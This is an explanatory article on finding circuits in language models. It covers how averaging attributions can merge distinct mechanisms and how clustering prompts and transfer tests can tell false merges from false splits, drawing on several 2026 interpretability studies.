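In a language model, researchers can compute attributions for the connections inside the network as well as for the words of the prompt. They usually use these internal attributions to find a circuit, a small subset of the network's components and connections that reproduces most of its behaviour on a task. One much-studied task is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the person who receives the drink. Researchers typically collect hundreds of such prompts and look for one circuit that covers them all. They thus treat the prompts as a single cluster, usually without testing whether the model uses the same mechanism for every prompt.

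### How researchers find a circuit

The main components of a transformer are attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Every component can read the output of the earlier ones, so even GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, has 32,491 connections between components. Llama 3.1 8B, a larger open model, has about a million.

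Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual way to choose among them:

1. Pair each prompt with an altered one, such as "10 + 50 =" with "27 + 13 =".
2. For each prompt, score every connection by how much the output changes when that connection carries its value from the altered prompt instead.
3. Average each connection's scores over all the prompts.
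4. Keep the connections with the highest averages, for example the top 5 per cent.
5. Disable all the other connections and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains.

Testing a million connections one at a time takes too long, so most programs estimate the scores from gradients. Rai and colleagues mainly use a version based on integrated gradients.

Researchers call the result of the last step faithfulness. Let *m* be the average lead of the right answer over a wrong one in the model's raw scores. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* is

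$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where *G* is the full model and ∅ is the model with every connection disabled. If "Mary" leads "John" by 4 in the full model, by 0 with everything disabled and by 3 with only the circuit active, the faithfulness is 0.75. It can exceed 1 if the disabled connections were holding the right answer back, and it is negative if the circuit does worse than no circuit at all.

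Averaging the scores makes sense only if the model processes all the prompts in the same way. Suppose that the answer depends only on connection A for half of the prompts, and only on connection B for the other half. Each connection scores 1 on its own half and 0 on the other, so both average 0.5 and both enter the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is 1, although no prompt uses both connections. If only 2 per cent of the prompts depend on B, its average is 0.02, and it may be left out in favour of connections that matter slightly to every prompt. Faithfulness would still be about 0.98. A connection also drops out if it helps the right answer on half of the prompts and harms it equally on the rest, because its average is zero. Opposite responses cancelled in the same way in the average curve of the product cluster.

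### One faithful circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested whether this happens in real models by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. Each entity-binding prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to fill in the contents of one box. The researchers found three circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, one from 600 addition prompts, one from 600 binding prompts and one from 300 of each, and tested all three on new prompts.

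| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task, which suggests that the model handles the two tasks differently. The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of its connections, 28 per cent belong to both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only to the addition circuit, 55 per cent only to the binding circuit and 2 per cent to neither. The mixed circuit is mostly the two single-task circuits combined, but someone who had only the mixed circuit and its high faithfulness might look for a single algorithm behind it.

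The same thing happened with all ten pairs of tasks the researchers tried with this method, across three models. The starkest case was in GPT-2, where the circuit for completing a repeated sequence of names scored −0.47 on the Mary-and-John task. The circuit from the mix scored 0.63 on both tasks.

With a cruder gradient estimate, two of nine pairs did not show the effect. One was addition and entity binding in Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on binding. Rai and colleagues therefore say that the procedure allows mixing, which faithfulness does not reveal, but that mixing does not happen every time.

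### Variants of one task

Prompts for the same task may differ in a way that affects how the model processes them. This is a more realistic risk than accidentally mixing sums with boxes. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing one thing at a time, such as the number of names or which box the question is about. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the prompts of the other variants. A transfer failed if the circuit performed worse than the one found for those prompts by more than the random variation between samples of test prompts.

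Across the three models, the circuits transferred in both directions in 43 of the 136 pairs of variants compared, in one direction in 86 and in neither direction in 7.

Results are hard to interpret when a circuit transfers in only one direction. In Qwen2.5 7B, another open model, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth-box circuit scored 0.93 on them. In the other direction, the eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 on first-box questions, higher than the first-box circuit's 0.80. The model may use the same mechanism for both, with something extra for the eighth box, or it may use two mechanisms that partly overlap. Rai and colleagues therefore see strong evidence of different mechanisms only when transfer fails in both directions.

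The most convincing of those seven pairs involve replacing names with labels, as in "Person X and Person Y went to the store". This change prevented transfer in both directions in all three models. Other cases are less clear. In Qwen2.5, for example, the eighth-box circuit scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth box, compared with 0.98 for the fourth-box circuit, a gap that barely exceeded the allowance for random variation.

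Comparing the circuits' connections would not have identified the pairs that transfer. The usual measure of overlap, the Jaccard index, divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. Even two circuits from separate halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58.

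### Clustering the prompts before averaging

To avoid mixed circuits, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before anyone averages their scores:

1. Score every connection separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, find the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99 per cent of the total attribution, and record every connection as in or out.
3. Compress these long lists to 20 numbers per prompt with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the prompts differ most.
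4. Cluster the prompts with k-means. The number of clusters comes from the gap statistic, which compares how tight the clusters are with what data without groups would give, or from the researcher if the number of variants is known.
5. Find a circuit for each cluster in the usual way, and test it on held-out prompts of every kind.

Recording connections as in or out discards their sign, so the method shares the weakness of clustering absolute attributions.

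Grouping prompts by internal attributions separated whole tasks well. In GPT-2, it divided a mix of Mary-and-John prompts and repeated sequences into seven clusters, none of which contained both tasks. Circuits from the four Mary-and-John clusters worked on that task but hardly at all on sequences, and the reverse was true of the other three. When the researchers split the same prompts at random as a control, every resulting circuit worked on both tasks, so the separation was not just a result of using smaller groups.

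However, seven clusters are a lot for two tasks. The three sequence clusters probably separate prompts that the model handles with the same mechanism. Each contained a mix of sequence variants, and their circuits all worked on sequences in general. In the earlier tests, circuits for the sequence variants had also transferred in both directions every time.

Within a single task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, the clusters matched the variants for all the Mary-and-John prompts and for 87 to 99 per cent of the binding prompts, against 50 per cent for a random split. But clusters can match variants just because the wording differs, so the circuits are the better test. In four of the seven pairs, different clusters gave circuits that clearly covered different variants. Random splits did the same in two, so the margin is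 small. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than splitting at random. The researchers also had to supply the number of clusters for these tests because the gap statistic gave too many. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about the model's mechanisms that still need to be confirmed with circuits.

Even a single prompt can involve several mechanisms, because a model can continue it in different ways. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) cluster a prompt's possible continuations jointly by meaning and attributions. They report that this finds groups missed by clustering on either one alone, and they check the groups by intervening in the model.

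### Different circuits that do the same job

A study can also make the opposite mistake and conclude from two different circuits that a model has two mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for this error in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common the words were in the model's training data. The model had to copy from earlier in the prompt, for example by continuing "A B C D … A B C" with D. The researchers used five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models built for research. They drew words from four frequency bands and from a natural mixture of the four. For each model and word source, they searched for a circuit on three sets of prompts, which gave 75 circuits. The search removes connections one by one and leaves out those whose removal hardly changes the output.

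In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words also had more connections. Someone who compared only the connections could easily report that the model has a special mechanism for rare words.

To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections shared by the circuits for all five conditions, added those found in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. The other bands gained 81 to 97 per cent as much as the band the added connections came from. Common words should not have benefited if they did something specific to rare words. About nine in ten of the added connections appeared in only one of the three repeated searches, so most of them reflect the search more than the words.

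Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Connections found in all five conditions recovered only 14 to 71 per cent. Redundancy probably explains the difference. If several connections can do the same job, the search keeps one and drops the others, and a small change in the prompts can change which one it keeps. The intersection of the five circuits then includes none of these connections, even though every circuit contains one that does the job.

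The researchers also ran each model on two prompts, copied its internal state at the final position from the first run into the second, and checked whether the second run then gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models, it did so at least 94 per cent of the time. Whether the two prompts came from the same frequency band made almost no difference.

The swapping figures are for the layer where swapping worked best, which was always at or near the end of the network. By then the state largely contains the answer, so a swap could succeed even if the model had reached the two answers in different ways. The transfer results are better evidence that the model reaches them in the same way.

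#### A case with two real mechanisms

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the right answer was the word that had followed the query word earlier in the prompt or an entry in a fixed table that the model had memorised. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling the later attention heads impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the later MLP blocks did the reverse. This showed, without a circuit search, that the two rules relied on different parts of the network.

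The researchers then ran their usual analysis on these six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule were useless for the other. The analysis can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct.

Mechanisms in a large trained model may be much harder to separate than two rules built into a tiny one. The main experiment covers only one family of models and one kind of variation, though a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", gave similar results. In the copying task, a circuit's own band kept a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the researchers disabled connections by setting them to zero, but this left the three largest models with almost no accuracy to compare.

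The test also treats a connection as the same wherever it operates in the text and whatever information it carries, so it would not detect differences in either. The researchers did find one difference in processing: the models settle on their answers in later layers when the words are rare.

#### Two circuits from the same prompts

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a circuit for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, then repeated the search on the same prompts with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. Both circuits produced the right name every time. Of the 2,351 connections in the two circuits, only 96 (4.1 per cent) were in both, about as many as expected by chance. Because the prompts were identical, differences between prompts cannot explain the low overlap, so low overlap alone cannot justify splitting a cluster.

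It is less clear that the full model uses both circuits. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about the same as guessing between the two names, even though nearly all of the second circuit remained. A circuit that can do a task alone may contribute much less when the rest of the network is active.

### The method and the size of the parts

The choice of attribution method can change a circuit more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks in five models, using the integrated-gradients method and another based on layer-wise relevance propagation. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, whereas integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Clustering circuits from both methods by overlap would therefore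 probably group them by method rather than by task.

The circuits from both methods could still be usable, since GPT-2 has at least two circuits for one task. A comparison between clusters therefore has to use the same method throughout. Circuits from another method are useful for checking a conclusion but not for measuring overlap.

Li and Subramani also varied the size of the parts in their circuits, using first whole attention heads and MLP blocks, then the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. The table gives their results for the integrated-gradients method.

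| | Whole components | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of a prompt's circuit that recurs in at least half of the task's prompts | 89% | 4% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from disabling a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Clustering prompts by whole components risks false merges, because almost all prompts look alike at that level, even those for unrelated tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, which probably do general work that any task needs. Clustering by neurons makes tasks easy to tell apart but risks false splits, because two prompts for the same task have little in common.

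### The same component with different inputs

An attention head can also take part in different mechanisms depending on the information it receives. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt. For each important attention head, the method finds the earlier components that make it attend where it does and the signal each one sends. It then clusters the prompts by how many of these signals their circuits share.

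On the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2's circuits formed two clusters, depending on whether the answer was the first or second name in the sentence. A small Pythia model's circuits formed more clusters, which followed the wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then". Because the task and the kinds of prompt were the same for both models, the clusters reflect how each model works and not only how the prompts look.

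Both GPT-2 clusters use the same attention head to copy the right name into the answer, but the head receives different signals in each. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair. When the answer is the first name, that mark is unavailable, and the circuit relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Comparing only the components would miss this difference. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call such interpretations suggestive rather than conclusive.

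Franco and colleagues did not test whether the circuits transfer, but Rai and colleagues did, using their own method on the same two name orders in GPT-2. The circuit from prompts with the answer second scored 0.55 on prompts with the answer first, close to the 0.59 scored by those prompts' own circuit. In the other direction, the transferred circuit scored 0.52, while the prompts' own circuit scored 0.85. By this test, the two mechanisms are not entirely separate. But a transferred connection carries whatever signal the new prompt produces, so even perfect transfer would not rule out the difference that Franco and colleagues describe.

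### Telling a false merge from a false split

The example of connections A and B shows why transfer tests are needed. In one model, half of the prompts need A and the other half need B. In another, either connection is enough for any prompt, and the search happens to keep A for one half and B for the other.

| | Each half needs its own connection | Either connection is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of a circuit found on all the prompts | 1 | 1 |
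| Overlap between the two halves' circuits | 0 | 0 |
| Faithfulness of A alone on the half whose circuit is B | 0 | 1 |

Faithfulness and overlap are the same for both models, and only the transfer test gives different results. An analyst who relied on faithfulness would keep the prompts together in both models, which is a false merge in the first. An analyst who relied on overlap would separate them in both, which is a false split in the second.

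An analyst can find a circuit for each cluster and test it on held-out prompts from all the others. If two clusters' circuits each work on the other's prompts, there is little reason to distinguish the clusters by their circuit connections. If neither circuit works on the other cluster's prompts, and the failures are clearly larger than the variation between repeated searches within one cluster, the clusters probably involve different mechanisms.

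In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words reached 92 per cent accuracy on more common words, but circuits for more common words reached only 72 per cent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, since the larger circuits contained most of the connections in the smaller ones. Size can't explain the 86 pairs in which Rai and colleagues found transfer in only one direction, because all the circuits they compared within a model had the same number of connections. Some of those pairs may involve mechanisms that partly differ.

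The test should keep only the connections in the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. In the Pythia models, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher under this looser test for the connections shared by all five conditions. An incomplete circuit can therefore appear to transfer well under the looser test.

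Swapping tests need a control for the disturbance they cause. Birardi and Paulo (2026) used one in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, although they grouped a network's internal detectors, not its prompts. On questions about state capitals, they weakened the detectors for one state and strengthened those for another. This changed the answer to the second state's capital in 72.8 per cent of 2,450 cases. Swapping random detectors, matched in number and layer, did so in 0.7 per cent, so general disturbance does not explain the result.

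For clusters of prompts, the analyst could swap the model's internal states between prompts at several layers before the answer has formed, and compare the swaps' success rate within clusters, between clusters and between random groups of the same size.
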